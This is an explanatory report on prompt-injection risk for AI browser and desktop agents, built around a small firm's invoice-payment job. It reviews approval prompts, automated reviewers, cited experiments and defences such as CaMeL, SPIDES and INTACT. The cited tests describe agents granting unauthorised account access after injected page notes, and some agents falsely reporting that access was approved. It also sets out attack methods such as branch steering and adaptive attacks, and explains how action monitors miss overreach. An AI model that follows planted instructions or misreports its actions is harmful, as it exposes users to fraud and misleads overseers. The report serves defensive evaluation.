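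| | Claude Cowork | Claude in Chrome | ChatGPT cloud browser | Codex in the desktop app and Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Auto, as the rollout proceeds; Manual on Enterprise | Auto in the Cowork side panel | Ask before a new website | Ask before a new website |
| Users can set permissions by | Folder, connector tool, desktop app | Website | Website | Website, desktop app |
| Always needs approval | Permanent file deletion; tools set to "Always ask" | Sensitive entries, authorisations, permission changes, permanent deletion | Actions that are hard to reverse or create a commitment | Sharing personal data, purchases, deletion, account permissions, messages |
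| Payment | Anthropic advises Manual or close supervision | Prohibited | After confirmation, where the site supports it | After confirmation |
| Administrators can restrict | Auto, connector tools that change data, web search | Sites, or the whole extension | Availability | Sites, uploads, downloads, apps, saved approvals, automated review |

A buyer considering Gemini in Chrome or one of Microsoft's agents should fill in the same five rows from the current help pages, then check the answers on the version the firm will use.

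### How often people approve without reading

Approval can't help if the agent fails to ask for it. Before releasing Operator in 2025, OpenAI tested it on 607 tasks involving risky actions, and Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. In a separate trial of 100 ordinary tasks without safeguards, the model made 13 mistakes, five of them severe or hard to undo, including an e-mail to the wrong person. OpenAI estimated that its safeguards, mainly confirmations, cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. That estimate is useful only if people notice the mistake when the agent asks.

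Anthropic's data on Claude Code, its coding agent, gives reason to doubt that they do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. The company attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who approve repeated requests stop paying close attention. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

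Most commands are probably harmless, and a careful reviewer would approve those too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. It is more informative to compare commands with plans for a whole job, which users rejected 39% of the time when Claude presented them. Users may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

Anthropic also ran an experiment that separates the two explanations better. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

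The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so 13.6% may understate how well a developer would protect real work. A bookkeeper checking a payee and an amount also has an easier job than someone reading a shell command. But low stakes are less likely to explain the decline within sessions, because the testers' stakes didn't change during a session.

Many users have reduced the number of approval prompts they see. As of June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Most of them had a rule that covered a whole programming language, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Frequent prompts can leave a firm with less oversight than it planned, because staff look for ways to avoid them.

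### Automated reviewers

Vendors have responded by asking users for approval less often and having a second model review the agent's actions. Anthropic launched auto mode for Claude Code as a preview in March 2026 and began making it the default on most paid plans in August. OpenAI offers automated review for eligible browser actions in Codex.

Anthropic has published the most detail about how such a reviewer works. First, a check scans what the agent reads, such as web pages and files, and adds a warning if the content looks like a prompt injection. A classifier then reviews the agent's proposed actions. Some actions skip the classifier, including reading files and editing files inside the project. For the rest, the classifier's fast first stage decides whether to block the action, and a slower second stage reasons through anything the first stage flagged.

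The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to get a bad action approved, and the tool results because they can contain an attacker's text. If a file tells the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier doesn't receive the file, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask for passwords to be sent there.

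Anthropic measured two kinds of error. A false positive blocks a harmless action, and a false negative lets a dangerous one through.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed, among 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

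The second stage nearly eliminates needless interruptions but misses dangerous actions more often. Anthropic chose that balance because blocking one harmless action in twelve would bring back the annoyance the reviewer was meant to remove. The 17% miss rate represents about nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misclassified the user's request as consent. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

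In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers rejected only six that auto mode had missed, so allowing either to block a command would have stopped 943 in total.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work, so the whole difference can't be credited to the reviewer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks designed to defeat it. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

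Anthropic sells the product and gains when agents run longer without interruption. Its figures are still useful, especially the misses it admits. But they come from coding, as Anthropic says in its October update on extending auto mode to its other apps, so they don't show how often Cowork's reviewer would catch a payment to the wrong supplier.

A reviewer without access to tool results may miss a fraudulent payment. If the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay a supplier, a transfer to that supplier's name matches the request, but the reviewer can't check whether the account number came from the firm's records or from a fraudulent e-mail. Anthropic acknowledges this trade-off for Claude Code, where the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented.

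Unlike the Claude Code classifier, Cowork's reviewer can see the latest screenshot when Claude uses a browser or the desktop. The screenshot should help it recognise what a click will do, but may also expose it to text that an attacker has placed on the page. The Claude Code classifier is designed to avoid that exposure. Anthropic recommends that users supervise closely or switch to Manual for work involving money, important files or messages sent in their name.

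### When the agent clicks "Approve"

Websites also have approval screens. When an outside application requests access to an account, the service shows the account holder the application's name and the access requested, then waits for a click to approve. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested what happens when an agent is using the logged-in session and can click to approve the request itself.

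He built agents with browser-use, an open-source framework, and two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page, and a short note on the page presented approving an outside application's access as part of the work. In the other, the user asked the agent to finish some setup tasks, and the page gave an address where the service would send the account's billing events from then on. The user had not mentioned the application or the address.

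Without a defence, the agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs. The note didn't tell them to ignore the user. When Hossen replaced it with a harmless one, the agents sent no such request in any of 92 runs, so they weren't granting access by default.

He also tested a case in which the user authorised access to one account and the page asked for access to a different one. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval for the page's account in all five runs. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and did not submit the approval in any of its eight runs. The equivalent for the firm is a payment to the right supplier but the wrong account number. Such a request looks normal, so the model has to compare the account numbers to catch the problem.

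Better wording on the approval screen didn't help. Claude Haiku 4.5 still approved every time when one version asked the reader to review the details first. Telling the model that only the user's task could authorise access reduced successful attacks from 10 in 10 to 7 in 10. With the same instruction, only 1 attack in 10 succeeded on pages that labelled the parties and used standard authorisation terms. A vendor that tests its safeguards on such pages could therefore overestimate how well they work.

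A check at the service worked. Before the agent started, the service received a record of exactly what the task authorised, and it rejected any request that didn't match. The agents still sent the unauthorised request in all 70 attack runs with this check, and the service rejected it every time. The service allowed the action in all 73 control runs, where the user's task named it.

Hossen tested the check under favourable conditions. He ran the service himself and could give it a correct record of each task, whereas a bank or mail provider would need a trustworthy way to receive one. He used a few fixed pages and at most ten runs per condition in most comparisons. His agents also lacked the safeguards of a finished product. Claude in Chrome, for example, is supposed to ask the user before granting any authorisation. The 73 out of 73 result shows how little an approval screen protects when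 the agent can press the button, but it is not an attack rate for products on sale.

In 49 of the 53 runs where the service had blocked the access grant, the agent's final answer to the user listed approving the grant as a next step. A user who trusted that advice could click the button and grant the access themselves. In two other runs, the agent reported that the access had been approved when it hadn't.

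### Conditions for useful approval

An approval request should name the exact action, with details taken from where the action will happen, such as the bank's payment form. The agent's summary isn't a safe substitute, because it may repeat what an attacker wrote. A bookkeeper can't check a payment from a request that only asks for permission to visit the bank's website.

The timing of an approval matters because it can't account for what the agent reads afterwards. Reviewing a plan at the start can expose a misunderstanding of the job, and users do seem to engage with plans. But the bookkeeper can't find a changed payee in a plan that Claude wrote before it opened the supplier's e-mail. Standing permissions have the same weakness, because "Always allow" remains in force after the agent has read something hostile. Where a product lets administrators limit an approval to one message, doing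 so is safer for a bank or a mailbox.

Approval requests must also be rare enough for people to read them. The testers' decline from 17% to 5% suggests that a firm loses protection when it adds prompts for routine steps. The agent can read a page or open the invoice under fixed limits or an automated reviewer, so that the bookkeeper can focus on reviewing the payment and the outgoing e-mail.

Finally, the computer must execute only what the person approved. If the bookkeeper approves £480 to one account, the program must refuse any other sum or account, even if the page changes or the agent tries again. Hossen's agents did try again, sending 103 requests in the 70 blocked runs. A bank can meet this condition without trusting the agent by showing the payee and amount in its own app, waiting for the bookkeeper's approval there, and executing only that payment.

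## Published defences: how they work and what each guarantees

A bank that shows the bookkeeper the real payee limits the damage from a misled agent, but only after the attack has reached the payment form. Researchers have also tried to stop attacks earlier. Some defences make attacks less likely to succeed, by training the model to ignore instructions in what it reads or by running a classifier over the text. Others change the program around the model so that a whole class of attacks can't work as long as certain assumptions hold.

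If a classifier misses one hostile e-mail in fifty, an attacker who sends fifty can expect about one to get through. A defence with a guarantee covers every possible wording of an attack, but it may protect nothing if one of its assumptions is false. A buyer therefore has to ask what the guarantee assumes and whether the firm's own websites and tools meet those assumptions.

### Training the model and screening what it reads

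According to *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), most defences in products today only make attacks less likely to succeed. Training the model to prioritise its user's instructions over text in a page or file requires nothing from the buyer and doesn't interrupt the user.

Researchers can test a classifier by itself. Wang and colleagues tested five injection classifiers on pages from X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms, using 100 pages with an injection and 100 clean pages for each site. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates across the five sites.

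| Detector | Injected pages missed | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WebSentinel | 0–1% | 6–44% |
| WARD | 0–2% | 26–47% |
| PromptArmor | 0–18% | 12–44% |
| BrowseSafe | 41–64% | 7–39% |
| DataSentinel | 27–100% | 0–85% |

WebSentinel missed no attacks on GitHub and flagged only 6 clean pages there, but it flagged 44 of the 100 clean Google Forms. Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the five defences is dependable. Some of the team also worked on WebSentinel and DataSentinel, so they had no obvious reason to make those two look bad.

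A detector that flags a quarter of ordinary pages would invite the same approval fatigue as frequent permission prompts.

### Attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defence against attacks written in advance. A real attacker can watch an attempt fail and revise it, which is called an adaptive attack. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences this way and got past all of them, with success rates consistently above 50%.

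*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported worse results. Its attacks broke 12 recent defences, most of them with success rates above 90%, although most of the 12 had been published with reported rates near zero. Some were designed to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model misbehave, so not all of them are relevant to the invoice agent.

*The Attacker Moves Second* used four kinds of attack. The first used reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model learns from the attempts that succeed. The second used gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the target model's answer. The third was an automated search, and the fourth relied on people. The researchers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so companies that sell agents helped produce this evidence.

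A fraudster who e-mails a small firm lacks the access to the model's internal workings that gradient-based attacks require, and the firm won't report which e-mails nearly worked. But a fraudster who knows which product the firm uses can subscribe to it and practise attacks on it. A near-zero attack success rate against a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety.

Later work hasn't clearly reversed this finding. WARD, a 2026 detector whose developers describe it as adversarially robust, missed almost no attacks in the test by Wang and colleagues. But nobody had tailored those attacks to WARD, and it flagged at least 26% of the clean pages on every site. Researchers have made a bigger change in how they test the other group of defences. Zverev and colleagues let the attacker choose the model's answer whenever the model has read something hostile. Iqbal tells the model to behave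 like an agent that obeys injected instructions. Both tests measure what an attacker can do after fooling the model.

### Can prompt injection be solved?

In December 2025, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", in a post on protecting ChatGPT Atlas that Iqbal quotes. The same month, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

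David C's reason is a technical limit of current models, which a new kind of model could remove. OpenAI's comparison with scams would still apply, because people can tell instructions from data and still fall for fraud.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) sounds much more confident. It says its design eliminates "the arbitrary-instruction injection class entirely", meaning attacks that add an action the user's plan never contained. This is consistent with the two warnings, because hostile text can still mislead a model in the system, but the model that reads the text cannot choose new actions.

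What remains is false information, such as a swapped account number, because no separation of instructions from data can make an invoice honest.

### CaMeL: fixing the steps before reading anything

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on an idea that Willison proposed in 2023, the "dual LLM" pattern. One model plans and never sees untrusted content. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. CaMeL then adds information-flow control, which means tracking where data came from and blocking flows to places it may not go. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) and Foerster and colleagues describe it, a job runs as follows:

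1. The planner receives the user's request and writes the whole job as a program, in a restricted form of the Python language.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs this program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from an e-mail or file, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value such as an amount.
4. The interpreter stores the value under a name and attaches a record of where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these records capabilities, though they work more like labels than like Hardy's tokens.
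5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the requested action, the values in it and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

The design assumes that the user's request is honest, that the interpreter works correctly and that someone has written sensible policies. Under those assumptions, hostile text can't add, remove or reorder steps. It can change only the value that the quarantined model returns, and the policies are meant to handle that.

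*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the policies are more fine-grained than a sandbox's limits, because they can block a particular message without disabling the mail tool.

The choice of Python makes the programs harder to check in advance. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Python's flexible data types and the way errors can interrupt a program prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. The paper recommends a purpose-built language with simple conditions and loops that must end. CaMeL also checks its policies only when each tool is called, so a job can fail halfway, with the invoice saved but the payment refused. *CaMeLoT* combines CaMeL with temporal logic, a formal way of stating the order in which events must happen, so that software can check a plan before it starts.

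CaMeL also can't handle requests whose steps are in untrusted text. If the bookkeeper writes "do whatever the supplier's e-mail asks", the planner can't write a plan because it doesn't see the e-mail.

### The invoice job in CaMeL

The invoice job suits the design better because the firm knows the steps before anyone opens the mail. If the firm gives CaMeL specific tools for mail, files and payments, the planner can write part of the job in advance. The table separates that part from what depends on an outsider.

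| Step | What the planner can fix in advance | What still comes from an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Log in to the webmail | Everything | Nothing |
| 2. Download the invoice | The sender and dates to search for | Which messages match, and the attachment |
| 3. Save it to the accounts folder | The folder and a naming rule | The file's contents |
| 4. Log in to the bank | Everything | Nothing |
| 5. Type the payee's details | Which fields to fill, and the account number if it comes from the firm's records | The amount, and the account number if it comes from the invoice |
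| 6. Submit the payment | The action and the policy that governs it | Whatever step 5 took from the invoice |
| 7. E-mail the supplier | The recipient on file and most of the wording | The invoice number |

Suppose the invoice contains a planted instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The quarantined model may try to follow it, but the model has no mail tool, and the program has no line that forwards mail. At worst, the model returns a strange value for the invoice number.

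An attack on the account number can succeed if the program takes the number from the invoice. The quarantined model can return the attacker's number, and the interpreter will then send the planned payment to that account. The firm loses its money even though the guarantee about steps still holds, because the attack hasn't changed any step.

The labels can prevent this. They record that the account number came from a supplier's e-mail, and the firm's policy can block any payment whose account number has that source. The program would then have to look the number up in the firm's own supplier list. The amount can still come from the invoice, because the firm has no other source for it, but a policy can cap it or compare it with the purchase order.

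The label records where the account number came from, not whether it is correct. CaMeL would therefore refuse a new number e-mailed by a supplier who really has changed banks, as well as one e-mailed by a fraudster. Someone at the firm has to ring the supplier on a known phone number to confirm the change, then update the list of approved accounts. The agent must not be able to edit that list, because the policy is only as reliable as the list.

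The planner also has to write a separate branch for each unexpected case, since the program might find no invoice, two invoices, or one that the firm has already paid. A branch might, for example, stop the program and ask the bookkeeper. This is manageable with a handful of specific tools.

### Planning for a screen the planner can't see

Planning without access to the screen is much harder when the agent has to use the bank's ordinary website, because the planner gets no information about where the buttons are, whether a cookie notice covers the page or whether the last click worked.

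Foerster and colleagues found that screens are more predictable than this suggests. Their planner writes a long program with a branch for each situation it expects. In each part of the program, a quarantined vision model first describes the screen or locates a button. A second quarantined call compares the description with what the planner expected, such as "the login page is open", and answers true or false. The interpreter then takes the matching branch and clicks or types.

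CaMeL's plans for computer use averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches on AgentDojo, an earlier test with specific tools. Roughly half of each computer-use plan was for situations that didn't arise.

The researchers assume that the attacker controls part of what the agent sees, such as an advertisement, but can't reach the planner. They also assume that the attacker knows the user's task and can roughly predict the plan. Even under those conditions, the attacker can't add an action that the planner didn't write.

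The defence greatly reduces the agent's ability to complete tasks. The undefended agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 109 of the automatically graded OSWorld tasks in this study. With the defence, the researchers' system completed 31 of those 109 on a single attempt and 62 within five attempts. Their headline claim that the design retains up to 57% of performance is based on the five-attempt result.

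Counting five attempts makes sense in a benchmark, where software can check which attempt worked and the test environment resets each time. But five attempts at a payment could mean five payments, so the relevant figure for the invoice agent is 31 out of 109, or 28%. The undefended agent was also limited to 15 steps per task, which kept its score well below the published one.

The result depended much more on the planner than on the vision model that processed the screen. With three very different vision models, the system completed 39 to 41 of the same 60 tasks within five attempts. Foerster and colleagues therefore expect better planners to reduce the loss. Planners have improved since the study, but the researchers haven't shown how much of the loss that recovers.

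An attacker can also exploit the branches, in an attack the researchers call branch steering. False information on the screen leads the quarantined model to a wrong answer, which sends the program down a branch that suits the attacker. In one demonstration, an advertisement posed as a cookie notice. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and landed on the attacker's website. In another, invisible changes to an advertisement's image made the vision model return the wrong position for a click.

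The researchers tried two checks against these attacks. The first compared the vision model's answer with the page's underlying code, and it stopped the fake notice in some kinds of advertisement but not in others. The second got a second opinion from an independent model, but the image attack got past it even when the researchers tuned it so strictly that it raised many false alarms.

Cookie notices are an easy target because almost every plan has a routine for them. Steering a bank transfer would be harder because the attacker would need to mislead several calls in a coordinated way. But this version of CaMeL has lost some of its protection against a wrong account number because it omits the policies, partly because a click at a pair of screen coordinates gives a policy little information to check. A developer could restore the check with a payment function, if the bank offers a way to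 connect one.

### Asking before data crosses between sites

Other defences let the agent read a page and then decide what to do, as usual, but check its subsequent actions. SOPGuard, by Wang and colleagues, extends the same-origin policy from a page's code to the agent. It is meant to prevent thefts in which an agent reads a balance on a bank's page and then types it into another site's form.

SOPGuard labels everything the agent reads with the origin of the page it came from. If the agent combines or summarises material, the new text inherits the labels of its sources. When the agent is about to write text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin. If any label differs, it pauses and asks the user.

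The hard part is working out which sources a new piece of text came from. SOPGuard prompts the agent's own model to identify them, because attaching the labels of every page the agent has seen would cause almost constant interruptions. In tests with material from up to ten origins, two of the three models nearly always identified the right sources, while the smallest, GPT-5.4-mini, made more mistakes.

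Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard into BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent. Without it, attacks refined by a program over several rounds got GPT-5.4 to leak data from an imitation bank page in 50% to 100% of runs, depending on which site received the data. In the main tests with SOPGuard, no data moved from one site to another without a request for approval. The browser completed about as many ordinary tasks as before and took 2% to 6% longer.

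SOPGuard's result of zero provides weaker assurance than CaMeL's guarantee, because SOPGuard relies on a model that reads hostile text to trace where data came from. When the researchers wrote attacks that also tried to corrupt this tracing, a few more succeeded. They acknowledge that stronger attacks of this type may be possible.

SOPGuard also ignores anything that happens within one site. If a supplier's e-mail gets the agent to forward the firm's other invoices, the data never leaves the webmail's origin, so SOPGuard doesn't request approval. It doesn't check clicks that carry no text, such as a click on "Delete".

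The bookkeeper would see an approval pop-up when the invoice agent copies the account number from the webmail to the bank. The pop-up names the two sites, which are the same whether the number is genuine or an attacker's. The bookkeeper expects the agent to copy something from the invoice to the bank, so they would probably approve.

### SPIDES: labels on each part of a page

Zverev and colleagues argue that the same-origin policy is the wrong rule for agents because it forbids harmless copying between sites and permits leaks within a single site. SPIDES, their information-flow control system for browser agents, gives each part of a page an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a list of who may read it.

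Website operators assign the labels. A shop would mark its prices as trusted, its customer reviews as untrusted, and a saved card number as readable only by the user and the shop. The user keeps a list of sites whose operators they trust. On every other site, SPIDES treats all content as untrusted and public.

The agent first sees a page with the untrusted and private parts replaced by placeholders. It can send a placeholder's contents to a quarantined model and receive another placeholder back. It can also reveal the contents to itself, but then everything it does afterwards carries the stricter label. The rules for acting without the user's approval are short:

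| Action | When the agent may go ahead without asking |
|---|---|
| Read a page | Always |
| Fill in a field without submitting it, on any site | If nothing untrusted has influenced the action, or if the site may read the data |
| Click, submit or open a page on a site outside the trusted list | The same |
| Click, submit or open a page on a trusted site | Only if nothing untrusted has influenced the action |
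| Run code in the page | Never; SPIDES blocks it |

SPIDES is strict on trusted sites because the user has accounts there, so a click could spend money. It doesn't determine what a button does.

To test SPIDES, the researchers built MicroNet, a closed set of 28 imitation websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They let the attacker dictate the model's answer whenever hostile content reached the model. No attack succeeded against SPIDES with any of five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Between 53% and 73% succeeded against SOPGuard, mainly because many of the attacks stayed within one site or tried to trigger an action rather than leak data. SOPGuard's guarantee doesn't cover those attacks, so the comparison reflects the limits of its rule more than the quality of the software.

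SPIDES completed between 67% and 86% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. With some models it completed slightly fewer tasks than the undefended agent, and with others it completed more. Claude Opus 5.5 did better with SPIDES, partly because the model's own safety filters had refused tasks that showed it passwords, and SPIDES hid the passwords. Each completed task needed 1.84 approvals on average, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard.

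All these figures are based on a user who approves every harmless request and refuses every dangerous one, which the testers in Anthropic's experiment did not do. SPIDES guarantees only that untrusted text can't cause a payment unless a person agrees.

In the invoice job, the supplier's message would appear as a placeholder. The quarantined model could find the account number in it, but the agent would have to reveal the number to type it. After that, the agent would need approval for each click on the bank's site and for sending the e-mail. If the bookkeeper put the account number and the amount in the original request, the agent could pay without revealing anything from the invoice, and SPIDES would not interrupt.

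The guarantee depends on labels that ordinary websites don't have yet. On a trusted site, SPIDES treats any part without a label as trusted and public. If the firm lists its webmail as trusted and the provider hasn't marked incoming messages, SPIDES treats a stranger's e-mail as trusted. If the firm leaves the webmail off the list, SPIDES treats the firm's private mail as public. Until mail providers add labels, the guarantee doesn't cover e-mail, the invoice agent's most exposed channel.

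Zverev and colleagues compare the work of labelling to adding accessibility information for disabled users, which many sites already do. They say the readers' list can't always distinguish two people on the same site, so some leaks within a site are still possible.

### INTACT: deciding on one element at a time

Iqbal doubts that website operators can supply such labels, because third-party scripts keep changing a page after it loads. In tests of an earlier defence that hides untrusted parts of a page, even one wrongly labelled element raised the attack success rate from 0% to 6%.

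His system, INTACT, takes its information from the browser instead. The browser already knows that a link can open a page and that a paragraph can't. INTACT adds a record of which script created or changed each element, so that it can recognise third-party content even when it sits in the site's own page. It then plans a task in an unusual way:

1. It cuts the page into chunks, and the model picks the chunk where it can best do the task.
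2. The model sees the elements in that chunk one at a time, along with the user's request and a list of the actions chosen so far. It never sees the text of two elements together at this stage.
3. For each element, the model decides whether to click it, type in it, select something or leave it alone.
4. The program around the model ties each decision to that one element and rejects anything the element can't do.
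5. Before acting on third-party content, the program asks the user.

A hostile note that reads "click the other button" therefore has no effect. The model reads the note only while deciding about the note itself, which contains nothing to click, and the note is no longer in its input when it decides about the button.

Iqbal tested INTACT on copies of 1,091 real web pages, inserting one attack in each and telling the model to obey injected instructions. An ordinary planner, which reads the whole page at once, followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% got through the planner, and the most any of these could do was trigger a request for the user's consent. Nearly all of them used the attacker's own page elements, such as a "Continue" button that looked like the next step of a form. None of the 546 attacks that tried to have page data typed into the attacker's own field obtained the data.

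Users would see few of these requests in normal work. On 979 of the 1,091 pages, the harmless task required no action on third-party content. The other 112 pages did require it, often because of a cookie notice.

How much INTACT reduces usefulness is less certain. Iqbal reports that it disrupted 3.7% of tasks, meaning the 40 cases where a judging model found only the ordinary planner's plan suitable. But the judge was the same model that made the plans, it couldn't decide about a third of them, and nobody carried the plans out. The judge also rated 10% of INTACT's plans as unsuitable, against 4.9% of the ordinary planner's. Planning with INTACT took a median of 83 seconds instead of 2.5. Iqbal estimates that running the decisions in parallel would cut this to about 12.5 seconds, but he hasn't built that version.

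INTACT assumes the website is honest and trusts whatever its servers and scripts deliver. That includes a supplier's e-mail, which INTACT would treat as part of the webmail. The e-mail's text still couldn't direct a click on another element, but the agent might click a link inside the message without asking. The study also leaves out attacks that span several pages, but the invoice job moves from the webmail to the bank.

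The isolation that blocks theft would also stop the agent from copying the account number out of the invoice, because the model has no access to the e-mail when it generates what to type at the bank. It can type only what the user's request supplies. To use INTACT for payments, the bookkeeper would have to read the invoice, check the account against the firm's records and put the account number and amount in the request.

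## How often attacks succeed: reading vendors' figures beside independent tests

Most agents on sale rely on a trained model and classifiers rather than on designs such as CaMeL or INTACT, so buyers have to judge them partly by attack success rates. These rates can differ widely even for one model. In its own browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, which newer Anthropic models have since replaced, Anthropic measured a rate of 1.4% with its improved safeguards and 8.0% with none. The security firm Gray Swan measured 4.7% for a single attempt and 63% for a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reported 83% for the same model on tasks that combined web and desktop work.

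All of these figures can be correct, because the testers differed in how many attempts they allowed, which safeguards they switched on, what they counted and what kind of task they set.

### One attempt or many

An attacker who can e-mail the invoice agent once can e-mail it again at almost no cost. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the next, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

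1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, this comes to about 40% for 50 attempts and 63% for 100. An agent that resists 99% of attacks may still be a poor choice for a mailbox that anyone can write to.

Real attempts are not independent, though. Some vendors have published measured rates for both one attempt and many, so the formula can be checked against them. The table uses Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as quoted in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026), and a test, reported by VentureBeat, of Opus 4.6 on a graphical screen.

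| Model | Measured, one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the attack success rate in every row, most of all when there are many attempts, probably because p is an average over scenarios of very different difficulty. Suppose a test has 100 scenarios. In 98 of them no attack ever works, and in the other two each attempt works half the time. The average success rate for one attempt is 1%, so the formula predicts 63% after a hundred attempts at each scenario. The measured rate would be 2%, because attacks succeed only in the two weak scenarios.

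A vendor could truthfully publish an attack success rate of 1%, but that rate offers little reassurance to a firm whose job resembles one of the weak scenarios. Two hostile e-mails would have a 75% chance of success against that firm.

The formula can also underestimate the risk because it assumes that p stays the same. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better on the tenth try than on the first. Measuring the success rate at several numbers of attempts avoids both problems and shows whether the risk is levelling off. The rate for Opus 4.5 nearly doubled between 10 attempts and 100, so the risk was not levelling off over that range.

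### Attacks or scenarios

Even when two testers allow the same number of attempts, one may report the share of attempts that succeed and the other the share of test environments in which at least one attempt succeeds. If an attacker makes 100 attempts in each of ten environments and succeeds once in each, the first tester would report a success rate of 1% and the second 100%.

Anthropic reports that 1.4% of the attacks Opus 4.5 encountered in browser tests succeeded. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, so the chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds must be at least 1.4% and could be much higher.

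A rate per scenario is usually more useful to the small firm, because one payment to the wrong account is enough to harm it. A rate per attack is better for comparing two versions of a safeguard, because it falls when the safeguard blocks more attempts, even if a persistent attacker still gets through eventually.

### Safeguards, screens and attackers

Anthropic's chart also shows how much the safeguards around the model reduce the success rate of attacks. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 13.8% for the model alone, 10.8% with the browser extension's older safeguards and 1.9% with the improved ones. A developer who builds a different browser agent on the same model may not have those safeguards, and should then expect a rate closer to 13.8%.

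Attack success also depends on the interface, so a buyer can't judge the risk on a graphical screen from coding results alone. VentureBeat reports that in a constrained coding environment, all 200 attack attempts on Opus 4.6 failed, even without safeguards. On a graphical screen, with the model's extended reasoning switched on, attacks succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced that to 57.1%.

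A fixed list of attacks makes it easy to compare models but understates what an adaptive attacker can achieve. Gray Swan's benchmark partly makes up for this by using attacks from its IPI Arena, a red-teaming competition in which entrants look for weaknesses in AI systems by attacking them with indirect prompt injections. These attacks are therefore stronger than ones a researcher might write quickly, but they don't adapt to the model under test.

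### What counts as a success

Liao and colleagues recorded two rates. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which a program could verify that the harm had happened. The attempt rate is the share in which a language model judged that the agent had pursued the attacker's goal at all. The attempt rate was always higher and reached 92.5% for one agent.

Many of those agents weren't capable enough to finish what the attacker wanted. A low success rate can therefore come from incompetence, and a more capable model that obeyed just as readily would do more harm. If the invoice agent opens the bank's form and types the attacker's account number but can't find the "Pay" button, a strict test records a failed attack, though the firm would still want to know about it.

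Testers also disagree about which outcomes are harmful enough to count. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) counted an attack as successful if a notice on the page persuaded an agent that its task was already complete and that it should stop. In the paper's tests of simple tasks, only this kind of attack worked, and the overall success rate was 6.16% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 6.88% against GPT-4o. For the invoice agent, such an attack would leave a bill unpaid, which is far less serious than paying a thief, but both would count equally toward the success rate.

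### What the newest system cards report

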